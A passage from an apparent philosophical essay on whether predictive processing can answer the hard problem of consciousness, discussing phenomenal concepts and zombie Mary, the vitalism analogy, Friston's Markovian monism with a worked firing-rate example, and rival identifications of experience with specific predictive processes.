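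Predictive processing could supply the details. Suppose that when Mary sees the berry, her visual system forms a mid-level hypothesis, and she then thinks about the hypothesis by reactivating it. Her textbook description of the same hypothesis depends on language and reasoning. No amount of reasoning with the description would reactivate the hypothesis, so she couldn't get from one concept to the other, even though both refer to the same brain state. Unlike illusionism, this account accepts that she really has an experience of red.

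Chalmers argues that no account of this kind can work. He asks whether a zombie would have the special concepts. If we can conceive of a zombie without them, then a physical description doesn't explain the concepts any better than it explains experience. If a zombie must have them, then the concepts can't explain what Mary learns when she leaves her black-and-white room. Zombie Mary would leave with exactly the same concepts as Mary, but Chalmers thinks she would gain only some abilities and learn nothing about what red is like, because she has no experience.

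The predictive version faces the second half of this dilemma. Engineers could build a system whose verbal reasoning can describe its visual hypotheses but can't reactivate them. If the concepts amount to no more than this, a zombie would have them too.

A materialist can answer that Zombie Mary learns just as much as Mary. The philosopher Katalin Balog suggests that a zombie who says "I am conscious" is saying something true about a state of her brain. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing, one of whom insists that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond any function. He thinks this zombie would be wrong, although a person who said the same thing would be right.

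That verdict is plausible, but it depends on imagining that the zombie has no experience. A materialist who thinks that experience is a state of the brain also thinks that any creature with the same brain has the experience, so she considers such a zombie impossible. She can admit that it is tempting to imagine one but deny that this shows what a real duplicate would learn. Chalmers's argument therefore counts more against the claim that phenomenal concepts close the gap than against the claim that the gap is compatible with materialism. To defend the second claim, she needs independent reasons to identify experience with a brain state, such as the argument from causes.

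### The mystery of life

Seth's hope that the hard problem will fade relies on a comparison with vitalism, the view that living things contain a non-physical force. Dennett makes the comparison more aggressively, imagining a vitalist who insists that biologists who have explained reproduction, growth and repair still haven't explained life itself. Nobody now takes that objection seriously, and Dennett thinks people should treat the hard problem the same way.

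Chalmers replies that real vitalists rarely argued like this. They doubted that physical mechanisms could perform the functions of living things, and their doubts disappeared when biochemists found the mechanisms. The philosopher C. D. Broad held a vitalist view of life in 1925, but he thought that being alive simply meant behaving in certain ways, and he didn't think the same of consciousness. The vital force was also something people proposed to explain what organisms do, so they could drop it when they had a better explanation. Experience is different because it is one of the things that need explaining.

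This answers the historical comparison well, but people can also believe that an account of what living things do leaves something about life unexplained. In *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature*, Schiffer (2026) argues that there is a "hard problem of life" alongside the hard problem of consciousness. Schiffer says that a chemical gradient *means* something to a bacterium, and that this meaning isn't in the physics of the molecules. Chalmers would say that we have no reason to believe in anything about a bacterium beyond what it does, and Dennett would say the same about people. Chalmers treats the two cases differently on the grounds that each of us has evidence of our own experience but not of the bacterium's meanings.

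Vitalists were confident that physics and chemistry could not explain life, and they were wrong. The comparison with them supports some caution about declaring what science can't explain, but it doesn't show that predictive processing will succeed where earlier accounts of consciousness failed. The hard problem could also fade because researchers became so busy explaining differences between experiences that they stopped asking why there is any experience at all. To show that the problem had been solved, they would have to state the answer, as biochemists can explain how cells copy their DNA.

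### Markovian monism

Friston, Wiese and Hobson use the mathematics of the free energy principle to examine the relation between mind and matter. They start with a system that has a Markov blanket, the boundary that statistically separates its inside from its outside, and show that two sets of probabilities apply to its internal states: how likely the states themselves are, and the probabilities they encode about what lies outside.

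A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose the firing rate of a group of neurons encodes the size of a berry, with 20 spikes a second corresponding to a best estimate of 20 millimetres. If experimenters disturb the group many times, its firing rate might at first average 30, with a standard deviation of 5, and then settle back to an average of 20 with the same spread. On a scale that measures how distinguishable two distributions are, this change has a length of (30 − 20)/5 = 2. This length describes the neurons' activity and can be calculated without any reference to berry size.

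Now suppose the rate rises from 20 to 24, so the estimate rises from 20 millimetres to 24. In good light, the standard deviation of the belief might be 2 millimetres, and the belief moves by 4/2 = 2 standard deviations. At dusk, when the standard deviation is 4 millimetres, the same rise in firing moves the belief by only 4/4 = 1 standard deviation. The beliefs before and after the rise therefore overlap more at dusk and are harder to tell apart.

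Friston and colleagues call the first way of measuring distance intrinsic and the second extrinsic. The same internal activity has both, and under the free energy principle one can describe it either as physical forces acting on the neurons or as evidence changing beliefs. Their view, which they call Markovian monism, holds that there is only one basic kind of thing, and that if a system has a mind, this is partly because it has a Markov blanket.

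They don't claim that the second description is a description of experience. They use "sentience" to mean only that a system responds to sensory input, and warn that one can also ascribe to a lectern the belief that doing nothing is the best way to persist. They then consider four philosophical interpretations:

| Interpretation | What is fundamental | Friston and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
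| Panprotopsychism | Properties that are not experiences but can add up to them | Unclear whether encoding a probability is a property of the right kind |
| Neutral monism | Something neither mental nor physical | Would give even single cells a mind |
| Dual-aspect theory | One reality with two aspects, neither reducible to the other | Doubtful, since each description can be translated into the other |
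| Reductive materialism | Physical things only | The most coherent, though the others remain possible |

They prefer the interpretation that people differ from simple organisms in degree. Both can be described in terms of beliefs, but a person's model covers many possible futures, and describing her this way explains much more of what she does.

They exclude dualism by assuming that having a Markov blanket helps to explain why a system has a mind. A dualist could accept all the equations but reject this assumption. They also reject neutral monism partly because they don't think single cells have minds, a view that doesn't come from the equations. They say themselves that the formalism doesn't settle these questions.

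This openness is an advantage in a scientific framework. Researchers with different views of consciousness can all use the free energy principle, just as physicists have used quantum mechanics for a century while disagreeing about what it implies about reality. But the same openness is a weakness in an answer to the hard problem. *The Awareness-First Theory*, a 2026 paper that takes awareness as basic, observes that Markovian monism relates the physical and informational descriptions without specifying why either should come with experience. The physical description is of neurons, and the informational one is of probabilities about berries. Proving that they fit together does not close the gap Levine described, which lies between both descriptions and feeling.

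Related proposals leave the same question open. Solms argues in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* that we can solve the hard problem only by reducing the mind and the brain's physiology to a single underlying abstraction, which he finds in free energy. Kiefer (2020) explores in *Psychophysical identity and free energy* the possibility that the brain's thermodynamic free energy directly encodes its variational free energy. That would tie beliefs to physics more tightly than Markovian monism does and give some substance to Seth's suggestion that the two kinds of free energy are the same. But a "belief" would still be a probability distribution, and a critic could still ask why having one feels like anything.

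Philosophical considerations could still favour one interpretation over another. The argument from causes counts against dualism, and simplicity may count in favour of materialism. Both considerations would apply equally if the brain didn't minimise free energy.

### Which problems belong to prediction

Chalmers's arguments, if they succeed, apply to every theory that explains consciousness by what physical systems do. He uses the same reasoning against theories based on chaos and on quantum mechanics. So the hard problem is no reason to abandon predictive processing for global workspace theory or for a theory based on metabolism.

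Other difficulties are specific to prediction. The brain seems to predict a great deal that nobody experiences, so a theorist can't identify experience with prediction in general and has to pick a particular process. Theorists disagree about which one. Solms and Friston choose the adjustment of precision, Whyte and colleagues choose posteriors suited to guiding a choice, and Clark, on his realist reading, chooses mid-level sensory inferences. Experience can't be identical to all three. "Identities need no explanation" is a fair reply when someone asks why a true identity holds, but it doesn't help decide which identity is true.

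A theorist who identifies experience with a process needs there to be a definite fact about whether that process is occurring. For prediction, there may be no such fact if Cao is right that the same neural signal can be called either a prediction or context without changing any empirical consequence. Friston likewise treats inference as one reading of equations that allow several. But whether a woman is in pain can't depend on which reading a scientist prefers. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) answer part of this objection in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. They argue that using the free energy principle doesn't confuse a model with the thing it models, but a description can be legitimate even if others also fit.

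This problem affects the workspace theory less, because whether a signal spreads across the brain doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. A predictive theorist could identify experience with something equally definite, such as feedback that carries the brain's finished model back to its input, or a signal's capacity to change what someone chooses. Her theory would then be easier to test, but she would have to show that it matters for experience whether the signals are predictions.
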